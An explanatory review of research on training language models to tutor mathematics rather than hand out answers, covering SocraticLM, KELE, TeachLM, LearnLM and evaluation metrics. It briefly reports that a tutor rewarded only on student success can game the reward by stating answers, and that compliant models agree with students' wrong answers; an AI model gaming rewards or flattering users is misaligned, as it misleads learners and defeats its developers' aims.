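# Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning of language models for pedagogical behavior

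## Why assistants give answers and how training can change that

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, mostly by having it imitate good replies and by rewarding the replies that people prefer. The resulting assistant is good at answering questions, which can help students but also lets them get homework answers without the practice. Researchers have therefore begun to train models further, so that they guide students toward an answer without giving it to them. Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) call this aim pedagogical alignment in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*. Most of the work so far concerns school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

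*SocraticLM*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a word problem. Julie read 12 pages of a 120-page book yesterday and twice as many today. Tomorrow she plans to get through half of what is left, and the problem asks how many pages that will be. A student writes that they don't know how to solve it. An ordinary assistant replies with a complete and correct calculation that the student only has to read: 24 pages today, 36 so far, 84 left, so 42 tomorrow.

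The tutor in the same illustration explains that they need to know how many pages are left, which depends on how many Julie read today, and asks whether the student can work that out. The student guesses 12. The tutor points out that Julie read twice as many pages today as yesterday, and the student corrects the answer to 24. The tutor then asks for the total since yesterday, and the conversation continues until the student works out that half of 84 is 42. The mathematics is the same as in the assistant's reply, but split into four questions (pages today, pages so far, pages left, pages tomorrow). From the wrong guess of 12, the tutor also learns that this student passed over the words "twice as many", which the assistant never finds out. Liu and colleagues argue that students who only receive finished solutions will fail on similar problems later. Their dialogue illustrates that argument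 but is not evidence for it, and only trials with real students can settle whether it is correct.

### Why ordinary training favors the answer

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) traces assistants' habit of giving answers to their training data and their reward. Pre-training text is full of questions followed by answers and contains very little good tutoring, as *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) also observes. In ordinary post-training, a rater compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one. A reply that computes 42 resolves the student's request, while one that asks how many pages Julie read today leaves it open, and any benefit from the question appears several turns later, in replies the rater does not score.

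*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by distinguishing R(m | h), the reward for a reply m given the conversation h so far, from R\*, the value of the entire conversation for the user's goal. Ordinary training raises the single-turn rewards, but the user cares about R\*, and a higher sum of single-turn rewards does not imply a higher R\*. *CollabLLM* therefore scores each reply by the R\* expected after it, estimated by having another model play the user for a few more turns. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model working on hard competition mathematics, this training raised the share of correct final solutions from 11.0% to 16.5%, while prompting the same model to ask more questions raised it only to 12.5%. The experiment supports the view that the reward's horizon shapes whether a model asks or answers. It provides no evidence about teaching, because the simulated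 users wanted a finished product, and a model can ask such users excellent questions and then do all the work.

Sonkar and colleagues measured models' tendency to favor answers by comparing the perplexity of hints with that of direct solutions. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. They found that models without tutor training tended to assign lower perplexity to the solutions.

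Students also push models to give answers. They mostly accept that a human tutor will ask questions back. With a machine, Jurenka and colleagues note, learners feel free to demand the answer or leave, and a model that post-training has made compliant is easy to talk out of teaching. This compliance also leads models to agree with a student's wrong answer.

Greater skill at the subject does not solve the problem either. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested models on mathematics tutoring from kindergarten to eighth grade in *From Solver to Tutor*. The leading models excelled at tasks with checkable solutions but struggled to apply teaching principles such as challenge and feedback.

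### How much help to give

In the Julie dialogue, the tutor uses what educators call scaffolding, which is temporary help, such as hints and smaller questions, that lets a student take a step they could not take alone. Socratic questioning is scaffolding done mainly by asking questions. These have to probe what the student thinks, so that the student finds the answer themselves.

It is hard to judge how much help a tutor should give. Koedinger and Aleven (2007), who studied earlier computer tutors, called this problem the assistance dilemma. With too little help the student stays stuck, and with too much the tutor does the work. If the tutor in the example had replied to the first message with "give it a try", a student who didn't know where to begin would still have been stuck. If it had replied "add 12 and 24, take that from 120 and halve the result", the student would have had to do only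 the arithmetic, without working out the method.

Some old evidence suggests that a moderate amount of help is best. VanLehn (2007) describes a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the complete assembly and asking the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". VanLehn also cites a study of college students reading about the heart with a tutor, where students who participated more in the dialogue scored higher afterward. This second result supports the claim less than it appears to, because students who already understand more may also talk more.

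Withholding answers is not good in itself, and direct explanation is better when a student lacks something that questions can't draw out. For example, a student who has never seen the formula for the area of a circle won't produce it because a tutor keeps asking. Beginners facing a new kind of problem often learn more efficiently by studying a worked solution, though this advantage shrinks as they gain skill. A student who asks why they should count today's pages first deserves a reason, and a tutor gives one in SocraticLM's training data. Even under the tutoring rules that Sonkar and colleagues used, the tutor gives a solution after several failed attempts.

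*Assistance dilemma*, a page on the wiki of the research center LearnLab, argues that neither side of the debate over direct instruction is simply right, because the best level of help depends on the goal and on what the student already knows. This makes it harder to design a reward, since one that only punishes telling pushes help toward its minimum for every student, including those who never learned the method.

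### The training methods and the data they need

The easiest way to make a language model act as a tutor is to write a system instruction, text that the model receives before the conversation begins, telling it to give hints and ask one question at a time. Jurenka and colleagues at Google tried this first. It worked for simple things such as matching vocabulary to a pupil's grade, but they found most good teaching too subtle to write down as rules, and the model's behavior was inconsistent. So they turned to training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies.

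Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate examples. The developer gathers tutoring dialogues and trains the model to assign a higher probability to each tutor turn, given the conversation before it. This requires whole dialogues with good teaching, which are scarce. In 2024 Jurenka and colleagues knew of only four openly available datasets of human tutoring, all with faults such as small size or poor tutoring. MathDial, a widely used dataset in this field, holds about 2,900 conversations between human teachers and language models playing students. Many developers have larger models write the dialogues instead. This provides enough dialogues, but their quality depends on how well those models can teach. However much data is used, SFT trains the model only on what a good tutor wrote, with no examples of tempting but worse replies to avoid.

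Preference data supply that contrast. Each item consists of the conversation so far, a chosen reply and a rejected one. For Julie's problem, the conversation might stop at the guess of 12; the chosen reply would ask what twice as many pages comes to, and the rejected reply would state that it is 24. A developer can use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies, and then train the tutor to write replies that score well. When the preferences come from people, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

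These methods need reliable judgments, which are hard to get in teaching. Raters disagree even about ordinary chat. Jurenka and colleagues point out that in tutoring, several different moves may be equally sound at a given moment, and it is unclear whether teachers or learners should judge them. A learner who wants to be finished will often prefer to be given the answer.

Reinforcement learning against a simulated student doesn't require example dialogues. A second language model plays the student, and the tutor model holds a complete conversation with it about a problem. The student model then attempts the problem several times, and a program checks its answers. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to rate text, may also check the conversation for bad teaching. These results are combined into one reward for the whole conversation, and training makes the tutor's turns more probable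 when that reward is higher than for other conversations about the same problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common procedure for this comparison. Because the reward covers the whole conversation, training can reinforce a question that only helps the student six turns later. The tutor also learns from situations its own replies create, whereas SFT shows it only situations from another tutor's conversations.

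The data are easy to find. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained on 10,000 mathematics problems with known numerical answers and no human annotation. Simulating the student and designing the reward are harder. A simulated student may respond to teaching in ways that no child does, and if the reward counts only the student's success, a tutor can earn it most reliably by stating the answer.

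### Measuring a tutor

Because of that last problem, researchers report the solve-rate gain together with the leak rate. The solve-rate gain is how much more often the student solves the problem after the dialogue than before it. If a simulated student gets Julie's problem right in 2 of 10 attempts before and 7 of 10 after, the gain is 50 percentage points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues let the student model see the dialogue during the later attempts, so a tutor that just writes the answer, "42", can produce a large gain. The leak rate is the share of conversations in which an LLM judge finds that the tutor gave the solution away.

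Their results for models they had not trained themselves show that either number alone can be badly misleading. After talking with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose assistant, the student's solve rate rose by 38.7 points, but the assistant leaked the solution in 61.0% of conversations. Google's tutoring model LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked in only 0.9%, but the student gained just 4.3 points. These numbers don't establish which model is the better tutor, because the assistant's gain may be mostly copying, while the tutoring model may be teaching something this test misses or leaving the student stuck. Leak rates from different papers are also hard to compare, since each depends on the judge and the wording of its instructions. For instance, the judge in Macina and colleagues' 2026 work also counts it as a leak when the tutor leaves the student only trivial work.

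A third instrument, *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), evaluates the tutor's replies themselves. It has seven tasks in three groups. Two test mathematical expertise by asking the model to solve word problems or break them into guiding questions. Three test understanding of the student by asking the model to judge whether a student's solution is correct, find the first mistake, or reach the right answer despite a wrong one in the conversation. The last two test teaching by asking the model to write the teacher's next turn in a real tutoring conversation, with a short prompt in one task and a longer prompt describing good tutoring in the other. Both teaching tasks also have a harder version with longer conversations. The conversations come from MathDial and from Bridge, a set of 700 excerpts from online tutoring in which expert teachers rewrote novices' replies.

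To score the teaching turns, Macina and colleagues trained a small reward model, which later papers call Ped-RM. They started from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 8,100 preference pairs. In 3,615 of these, the preferred reply is a MathDial teacher's early probing or focusing turn, and the rejected one is text from the reference solution. The other 4,521 pairs come from MRBench, where people had marked replies on eight criteria such as guidance, tone and revealing the answer; the reply that met more criteria is the preferred one. For a conversation x with preferred reply y₁ and rejected reply y₂, training minimizes

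−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m ),

where r is the score, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and m is an optional margin for pairs that differ more in quality. The loss falls as the preferred reply pulls ahead. Only differences between scores enter it, so a Ped-RM score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

On 482 pairs from Bridge that it had not trained on, the finished model scored the expert's reply above the novice's 84% of the time. LLM judges stayed below 70% even with detailed instructions, and reward models that do well at comparing ordinary chat replies barely beat chance, which is good evidence that a better chat reply is not the same as a better teaching reply. The benchmark's main measure is the win rate, the share of cases in which Ped-RM scores the model's reply above the human teacher's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialized in mathematics,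 solved 88% of the word problems but won only 6% of these comparisons. A general Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 60% and won 64%. The prompt can also matter a great deal. The longer prompt raised the win rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 50% to 82%, so a carelessly prompted assistant is a weak baseline for a trained tutor.

A worked example in the benchmark paper shows what Ped-RM detects. Margaret is making two mini croissant sandwiches for each of 24 people, and 12 croissants cost $8. The student correctly finds that she needs 48 sandwiches, but then assumes each sandwich takes two croissants and gets $64 instead of $32.

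| Next reply from the tutor | Ped-RM score |
|---|---|
| Praises the solution as clear and systematic | −5.09 |
| States the price per dozen and the four dozen needed, leaving 8 × 4 (the human teacher) | −1.91 |
| Asks how many sandwiches Margaret needs | 4.59 |
| Asks why the student multiplied 24 by 2 | 7.47 |
| Confirms the number of sandwiches and asks how many croissants each one takes | 7.66 |

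The order is sensible at the extremes, but the question in the reply that scored 7.47 is about a step the student got right. Macina and colleagues describe this reply as pointing to the exact error, yet 24 × 2 = 48 is the first line of their reference solution. Only the last reply in the table addresses the actual mistake, and its score is almost the same. This is roughly what one would expect from the training pairs, many of which compare a teacher's question with part of the solution. A high Ped-RM score is therefore good evidence that a model asks questions instead of giving answers, but weaker evidence that it asks the right questions. Win rates call for similar caution, because the human teacher's reply scored −1.91 and almost any question would have beaten it.

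## SocraticLM: fine-tuning on generated Socratic dialogues

The tutoring dialogue about Julie's book comes from the training data of SocraticLM, which Liu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024. They trained ChatGLM3-6b, a general chat model with 6 billion parameters, to imitate the tutor's side of about 35,000 such dialogues. SocraticLM is now dated, since its base model and GPT-4, which it was compared with, are both several generations old. It is still the clearest early example of supervised fine-tuning for tutoring, mainly because Liu and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time and reported what went wrong.

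### Generating the dialogues

GPT-4 wrote the dialogues, which are based on 11,147 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, and MAWPS, an older and easier collection. Each problem has a list of guiding questions, 3.3 on average, such as the four about Julie's pages. GSM8K already contained these lists, and GPT-4 wrote them for MAWPS. The lists keep the teaching uniform, because Liu and colleagues feared that a model shown many teachers' methods at once would mix them up.

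Three copies of GPT-4, prompted as a Teacher, a Student and a Dean, then act out the lesson. The Teacher opens with the first guiding question. The Student answers according to one of six profiles. Five are each weak in one respect (understanding the problem, understanding the teacher, calculating, knowing the material, or wanting to learn), and the sixth is strong in all five. The Teacher drafts a reply, and the Dean checks it before the Student receives it.

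In the Julie dialogue, after the guess of 12, the Teacher's draft asked the student to calculate 12 times 2. The Dean rejected this and asked instead how many pages Julie would have read today if she read 12 yesterday and twice as many today. The student then has to turn "twice as many" into a multiplication, which is the only hard part of that step. The Dean's rules also let the Teacher explain a concept directly when a student is struggling with it. The cycle repeats until the Teacher declares the lesson finished, after 5.3 rounds on average.

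The pipeline has two weaknesses that more data would not fix. The Student agent picks a new profile for every reply, so the same pupil can be poor at calculation in one turn and excellent at everything in the next. A real student's misconception persists, and a tutor has to work out what it is over several turns, which these dialogues rarely show. The Teacher's prompt also changes with the profile the Student has picked, so the Teacher is given a diagnosis that the finished model will have to make on its own.

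The Dean can also make a reply worse. In a worked example from its prompt, Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The Teacher asks how many she sold in May, and the student adds 48 and 24 and answers 72. The arithmetic is correct, but 72 is the total for both months. The Teacher then drafts a reply asking whether the 48 should be added at all, which is close to the mistake. The Dean rejects this draft for failing to point out a "calculation error" and tells the student to recalculate 48 plus 48 divided by 2, which gives 72 again. This example was in the prompt every time the Dean checked a reply.

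### Extra exchanges for four skills

The Student agent mostly played an all-round good student, or one who had trouble with calculation or knowledge, so the dialogues contained few of the awkward replies that real students give. Later research suggests that students simulated by prompting generally have this problem. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found that prompted student models ask for information and answer correctly more often than real students, and less often go off topic or just acknowledge what the tutor said. Student models fine-tuned on real dialogues behaved much more like real students.

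Liu and colleagues filled the gap with 22,000 single exchanges, each a student message and a tutor reply, aimed at four skills:

- Returning to the lesson after an off-topic message (2,000 exchanges). The messages came from 200 real questions that students had asked on online courses.
- Answering a student's question (6,000), such as why one should count today's pages first.
- Recognizing a wrong answer (10,000). For each of 2,000 moments in the dialogues, simple rules produced two wrong answers by changing a number or an operator, and GPT-4 wrote three more.
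- Recognizing a right answer (4,000). For the same 2,000 moments, GPT-4 wrote two correct answers in different words.

Together with the dialogues, this makes about 208,000 training examples, one for each tutor reply. Training adjusts the model to maximize the sum over all examples of

log p( Tᵢ₊₁ | I, T₁, S₁, …, Tᵢ, Sᵢ ),

where the Ts are the tutor's turns, the Ss are the student's, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the next tutor turn. I is an instruction to teach by asking questions, and it includes the problem, its answer and a worked solution. SocraticLM therefore tutors with the answer key in hand and does not have to solve the problem first. Liu and colleagues left the guiding questions out of the instruction, so that the model would learn to teach and not just copy the next question from its prompt. The precaution is only partly effective, because the worked solution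 usually goes through the same steps in the same order.

### What the scores measure

For the main test, ten annotators compared each model's next tutor turn with GPT-4's in 1,000 conversations, without knowing which was which. Liu and colleagues turned their choices into an overall score,

½ · (1 + (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)),

so GPT-4 gets 0.50 by definition. SocraticLM got 0.62. That would be the result if, in every 100 comparisons, it won 52, lost 28 and tied 20. Liu and colleagues describe this as outperforming GPT-4 by 12%, which is easy to misread as 12% better teaching. The score is a preference between single replies, and no student learned anything from either.

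The instructions to the annotators also favored the trained style, because they called for replies that are phrased as questions and don't give the answer directly. In one example, a student who has to share 35 cookies among 5 people has already said they don't know what 35 divided by 5 is, and now guesses 8. GPT-4 describes dividing 35 objects into five groups and states that each holds 7. SocraticLM suggests double-checking and asks what 35 divided by 5 is. Liu and colleagues prefer SocraticLM's reply because GPT-4 gave the answer away. But SocraticLM only repeated the question the student couldn't answer, so it is hard to call its reply better teaching.

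Each of the four skills had a test of 100 exchanges. The table gives the share each model handled successfully and the overall score.

| Model | Overall | Spots wrong answers | Accepts right answers | Explains well | Returns to the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6b (before training) | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| SocraticLM | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
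| SocraticLM without any extra exchanges | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| SocraticLM without wrong-answer exchanges | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| SocraticLM without right-answer exchanges | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

SocraticLM's leads over GPT-4 in spotting wrong answers and in explaining could be due to chance, since the test has only 100 items per skill. Its lead in returning to the lesson is too large to be chance, but it depends on a view of how a tutor should handle off-topic questions. When a student in the middle of a problem asked how to study grammar, GPT-4 answered the question, which counts as a failure on the test.

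A model trained on the 35,000 full dialogues alone, without any extra exchanges, still beat GPT-4 in the overall comparison but noticed only 27% of wrong answers. So imitating whole lessons taught the model to sound like a Socratic tutor, which annotators liked, but hardly taught it to check what the student had said.

Removing only the right-answer exchanges lowered the model's acceptance of right answers to 0.58, well below the 0.89 it reached with no extra exchanges. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the wrong-answer exchanges that remained. In those 10,000 examples, the tutor objected to a student's answer, and there were no matching examples in which the tutor agreed, so the model could fit the data by objecting to any answer.

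This explanation is probably right but incomplete, because a model that had only become readier to object would also have caught more of the wrong answers. This one caught fewer, 0.70 against 0.83, so it had also become worse at telling right from wrong. A tutor that gave every answer the same verdict would have recognition rates for right and wrong answers that add up to 1. The untrained model mostly just agrees with students, and its rates add up to 1.05. The sum is 1.26 after training without the wrong-answer exchanges, 1.28 without the right-answer ones, and 1.81 with both. The right and wrong answers occur at the same 2,000 points in the dialogues, so a model trained on both has to rely on the answer itself to tell them apart, because everything else is identical.

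Adding more dialogues could not replace this contrast. SocraticLM needed about 26,000 dialogues to outperform GPT-4, but when Liu and colleagues generated 25% more than the full set, the model became worse at recognizing wrong answers and its overall score fell. They suspect this happened because wrong-answer exchanges then made up a smaller share of the training data.

### Forgetting how to solve problems

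Training on narrow data can make a model lose abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. ChatGLM3-6b solved 62.4% of GSM8K problems before tutor training and 31.2% after training on teaching data alone. Liu and colleagues brought the figure back to 60.6% by adding ordinary problems with solutions, about one for every ten dialogues, and training on them in three ways. They then left out each of the three in turn.

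| Training | Overall teaching score | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ChatGLM3-6b) | 0.11 | 62.4% | 79.8% |
| Full SocraticLM | 0.62 | 60.6% | 81.4% |
| No problem-solving data | 0.58 | 31.2% | 70.1% |
| No separate training | 0.54 | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| No distinct instructions | 0.02 | 32.0% | 62.5% |
| No mixed prompts | 0.56 | 60.5% | 80.4% |

In separate training, the model learns from the dialogues first and then from the solved problems. When Liu and colleagues mixed the two, accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 15.9%, lower than when they used no solved problems. The order clearly mattered in their setup, but they don't explain why relevant data would do harm, and they report only one figure per setting, so it is hard to know how far to trust the size of the drop.

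The model gets one prompt for teaching and another for solving problems. Without these distinct instructions, its teaching score fell to 0.02, meaning annotators preferred GPT-4 nearly every time. Training had ended on solved problems, so without a prompt telling it to teach, the model presumably began solving the student's problem. Its accuracy also halved, so it must also have tried to teach when it should have solved.

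Mixed prompts matter least of the three. For every ten solved problems that stand alone, about one more comes with a worked example in the prompt. Leaving out the problems with worked examples barely changed accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because ChatGLM3-6b had already been trained on such prompts.

The SocraticLM paper attributes the forgetting to a disturbance of the model's parameters, but that fits poorly with its use of P-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters that steer the model, about 0.1% of its size according to *P-Tuning v2* (2021). The ability to solve problems was therefore probably still in the weights, with the added parameters steering the model away from using it. This would also explain why a fairly small amount of problem-solving data restored the model's problem-solving. Adding much more didn't help,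 and too much lowered GSM8K accuracy by 1.9%.

The evidence for the recovery is also narrow, because GSM8K and MAWPS supplied the solved problems, the problems in the dialogues and the test problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other test sets would give a more accurate picture, and later researchers have compared SocraticLM's accuracy with that of other tutors. Practice on MAWPS itself is the more likely cause of the small gain on that dataset, since accuracy there fell by almost ten points without the solved problems. Liu and colleagues speculate instead that answering students' questions gave the model a deeper understanding of the problems.

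In such later comparisons, "SocraticLM" may refer to a different model. CogBase-USTC, the account that released SocraticLM on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a version built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is newer and much better at math than ChatGLM3-6b. This version still uses separate prompts for solving and teaching, and the teaching prompt still includes the answer and the worked solution.

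### KELE: adding a lesson plan

Later developers kept the method but changed the dialogues. In *KELE*, Peng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object that SocraticLM and similar tutors copy the questions of Socratic teaching without its structure, so a lesson can jump between topics and stop without a summary. Their tutor instead follows five stages in order, without skipping any or going back: the student's question, probing of concepts, inductive reasoning, constructing a rule, and a summary by the teacher. The stages include 34 strategies, each designed for a particular student state.

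A consultant model judges the student's state, which determines the strategy, and a teacher model puts that strategy into words. To train the teacher, Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 6,803 dialogues about Chinese primary-school science, which people reviewed, and fine-tuned GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on them. Graduate students who rated single replies found that the trained model avoided overly direct answers 94.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for GPT-4o and 76.0% for GLM4-9B before training. When GPT-4o graded whole lessons for guidance on a five-point scale, the trained model scored 4.66 and GPT-4o itself scored 4.35.

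SocraticLM did worst of all the models, avoiding direct answers only 30.3% of the time. The comparison isn't fair enough to settle whether its Socratic manner carries over to another subject, because the test used the format of KELE's own data, including the consultant's advice, which KELE's model had trained on and SocraticLM had never seen.

EduChat, an earlier education model with Socratic training, avoided direct answers 90.7% of the time, more often than GPT-4o, but scored only 2.93 for guidance. A model can evidently learn to withhold answers without learning to guide students toward them.

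### TeachLM: records of real tutoring

In SocraticLM and KELE, a language model wrote both the teacher's and the student's lines. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) instead used real lessons from Polygence, a company that Perczel and Chow run. Polygence pairs students with tutors who hold or are pursuing advanced degrees, for projects such as a research paper or a podcast that typically last four to six months. It had over 100,000 hours of this tutoring on record. The company had first tried to build a tutor by prompting GPT-4. The prompts grew to as much as 1,000 words, but the model still could not reliably follow simple instructions such as avoiding long blocks of text.

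To prepare the recorded lessons for training, Perczel and colleagues transcribed them, identified the speakers from separate audio tracks, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro clean up the text. Gemini corrected the grammar, deleted interjections such as "gotcha", removed the tutors' personal anecdotes, and merged consecutive remarks by the same speaker. The model therefore imitates an edited version of real lessons, and some of what Gemini removed, such as the anecdotes, may help human tutors win students' trust.

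They used the same records to train a simulated student, which may be the more valuable half of the work. When real students talked with the GPT-4 tutor, they wrote about 26 words per turn and produced 10.5% of the words. An untuned Gemini model playing the student wrote 66 words per turn and produced 22.2%. Training on real students' turns brought the simulation much closer to their figures.

With this simulated student, they compared tutors on six simple measures. Students did almost 30% of the talking with human tutors and 5 to 15% with untuned models. Human tutors averaged 72 words per turn and asked one or two questions in turns that had any, while most models averaged 150 to 300 words and asked three or four questions. The models also ended conversations much sooner. The last two measures were how much the tutor learned about the student's background and whether it checked the student's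 coding skills before a coding project.

Fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o improved on all six measures. Student talk time doubled, and conversations ran about 50% longer. The models quickly learned to take shorter turns and ask fewer questions, but they did not fully learn to ask about the student's background even after far more training.

None of the six metrics measures whether a student learned anything or whether the tutor was right. Perczel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all of them through prompting alone, and that optimizing for them doesn't guarantee good teaching. The simulated student was also trained on the same lessons as the tutor, so the pair may reproduce the rhythm of those lessons more easily than a tutor and an unfamiliar student would. The only people who tried the finished model were staff pretending to be students, and Perczel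 and colleagues describe themselves as poor impersonators of students. The paper is a preliminary report by a company about its own data, but it does show that training on real records can change how a model holds a conversation, which prompting had failed to do reliably.

### The limits of imitation

These results are fairly consistent. Imitation readily teaches a model to keep its turns short, ask instead of tell, and return to the lesson, but it is worse at teaching the judgment behind a question, which depends on working out what a particular student has misunderstood. *GeoDial* (2026), which presents a dataset of geometry tutoring, reports a similar pattern. Two researchers compared 100 replies from before and after fine-tuning and found that the trained model made more teacher-like moves and managed the flow of the dialogue better, but that its replies could lose conceptual detail and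 sound like templates.

Having teachers write the tutor's lines gives a language model better examples to imitate, though a simulated student still limits what the teachers can show. For *ConvoLearn*, Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam (2026) collected 2,134 dialogues about earth science in which 323 certified teachers taught a simulated student called Jamie. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the better dialogues received teacher ratings competitive with those of a strong commercial model. But the teachers tutoring Jamie struggled to connect the lesson to Jamie's cultural background because, as far as they knew, Jamie had none.

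Part of the difficulty is that the training objective rewards the exact words of one reply. If the recorded tutor asked how many pages Julie read today, the objective penalizes a model that prefers to ask what "twice as many" means, much as it would penalize one that simply stated 24. *TACT* (2026) fine-tunes an English tutor on the turns of real teachers, and one variant eases this problem by generating several replies and training on those a judge selects as good. *TACT* also labels the student's latest move in half of the examples, so that the model can connect the teacher's reply with its reason.

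Such changes improve the examples, but training still doesn't reward the model for helping a student or penalize it for failing to. Perczel and colleagues chose reinforcement learning from human feedback as their next step. Google, which had far more control over its models' training, mixed teaching data into Gemini's general post-training.

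## LearnLM: training Gemini to follow teaching instructions

Google has trained Gemini to tutor in two different ways. In May 2024, Jurenka and colleagues presented LearnLM-Tutor, a separate version of Gemini 1.0 that they had fine-tuned on teaching dialogues, much as Liu and colleagues fine-tuned SocraticLM. Seven months later, Google dropped the separate tutor with a built-in teaching style and began training its models to follow system instructions on how to teach. It mixed the data for this into Gemini's general post-training.

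### LearnLM-Tutor

Jurenka and colleagues began by consulting people who might use an AI tutor. They held workshops in the UK with 60 learners, mostly university students, and 34 educators, mostly high-school teachers of science and mathematics. They also followed three adults through an online Python course, with researchers playing the AI tutor over chat, and interviewed six teachers and academics. Educators disliked the "wall-of-text" replies of existing chatbots. The Python learners wanted short messages, small steps, frequent checks of what they knew, and a tutor that didn't give too much away. But all three were interested in Python for its own sake, so they are a poor guide to what students want when they only need to finish their homework.

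Because good tutoring data were so scarce, the team created its own.

| Data | How Google produced it | Used in the final model? |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring | Paid educators and learners talked by text chat | No |
| Role-play | Language models played both tutor and learner; researchers filtered and edited the results | Yes |
| GSM8K dialogues | Language models turned GSM8K's guiding questions and solutions into conversations | Yes |
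| "Golden" conversations | Teachers wrote them, with some AI help, to demonstrate particular teaching behaviors | Yes, with double weight |

The team also added examples of safe behavior. It trained five successive versions of the model, and only the first two used transcripts of human tutoring. The transcripts contained off-topic remarks, such as reminders that time was nearly up, and the teaching was uneven. Jurenka and colleagues also concluded that people expect an AI tutor to behave differently from a human one. Perczel and colleagues later had more success with records of real lessons, but only after Gemini had edited them heavily, so some of the trouble may have come from using raw transcripts.

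In the role-play data, the learner model picked a state, such as making a mistake, and the system passed that state to the tutor model. This made the tutor's corrections more reliable, though the finished model has to detect mistakes without this information. Jurenka and colleagues found that the conversations written with teachers taught style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the generated ones taught more of the substance, such as how to find and correct a mistake.

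Jurenka and colleagues trained LearnLM-Tutor only with supervised fine-tuning. They considered reinforcement learning the most promising method for tutoring but had not yet used it. Gemini 1.0 had been trained with reinforcement learning for general helpfulness, which gave it an advantage in the comparisons.

### Seven evaluations against a prompted Gemini

The team compared LearnLM-Tutor with Gemini 1.0 with a detailed tutoring prompt. The clearest result came from educators who judged 189 pairs of conversations in which subject experts role-played learners with both tutors. The educators preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five questions, including which tutor better helped the student, and had no preference on the fifth, accuracy.

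More detailed ratings showed that fine-tuning had made the model more interactive, but gave only weak evidence of other improvements. When educators rated whole conversations, they favored LearnLM-Tutor on every item of the rubric except avoiding contradictions, but only two differences were statistically significant: it asked more questions that made the student think, and it gave the student more openings to respond. When educators rated single turns, the only significant gain was in promoting engagement. Sixty learners also answered seven questions after spending 45 minutes with one tutor or the other. Their answers differed significantly only on how confident they felt about applying what they had learned by themselves.

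Two evaluations were automatic. In one, prompted language models scored replies on specific tasks, such as pointing out a misconception, and LearnLM-Tutor did better on several of them. This lead was to be expected, because the team had used the same scores to guide development. The other evaluation, which resembles the perplexity comparison by Sonkar and colleagues, measures the probability a model assigns to real human tutors' messages, relative to conversation that involves no teaching. LearnLM-Tutor scored higher on this measure than the prompted Gemini did (p = 0.04).

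For the last evaluation, Arizona State University offered the tutor to students in an online programming course, and 74 of them used it. The team interviewed ten active users. Nine preferred it to the course's other sources of help, mainly because it answered at once. Five felt they had to check its answers or couldn't trust them. Three weren't confident they could keep learning to code without it, which is worrying in a tool meant to make students more capable on their own. The interviews didn't measure learning.

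A separate test of quizzes also suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model taught more than how well it judged learners' answers. When a learner asked for a quiz, LearnLM-Tutor followed the question, answer and feedback pattern 80% of the time, compared with 52% for Gemini 1.0. Teaching experts preferred its quizzes by about two to one. In its feedback, it recognized 82% of correct answers, up from 71%, but only 71% of incorrect ones, up from 69%.

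LearnLM-Tutor matched Gemini's scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. Jurenka and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence against forgetting, because the format of those tests may make the model revert to its old behavior, so they also checked facts in the tutoring conversations. Raters fully verified 93% of LearnLM-Tutor's factual turns and 96% of Gemini's, a difference that could be due to chance.

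The hardest decision was how much the tutor should withhold. Later versions improved on most of the rubric but gave answers away sooner than earlier ones. The team had made this change deliberately, after hearing that earlier versions slowed learners down and frustrated them with unnecessary questions. Each version had to use the same compromise for every learner.

### Why Google changed course

After the first report, schools, education companies, nonprofits and government agencies wrote to Google about trying its models. Google followed up with more than 20 interviews and asked its own product teams what they needed. *LearnLM* (2024) describes the conclusions and a new method.

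The LearnLM team had come to think that defining an ideal tutor's behavior was practically impossible, because what suits one age group, subject or culture may be wrong for another. A teacher who sets Julie's problem as practice may want the tutor to withhold the answer until the end, while the developer of a revision app may want it to give a full solution after one failed attempt. The team decided to leave that choice to the teacher or developer.

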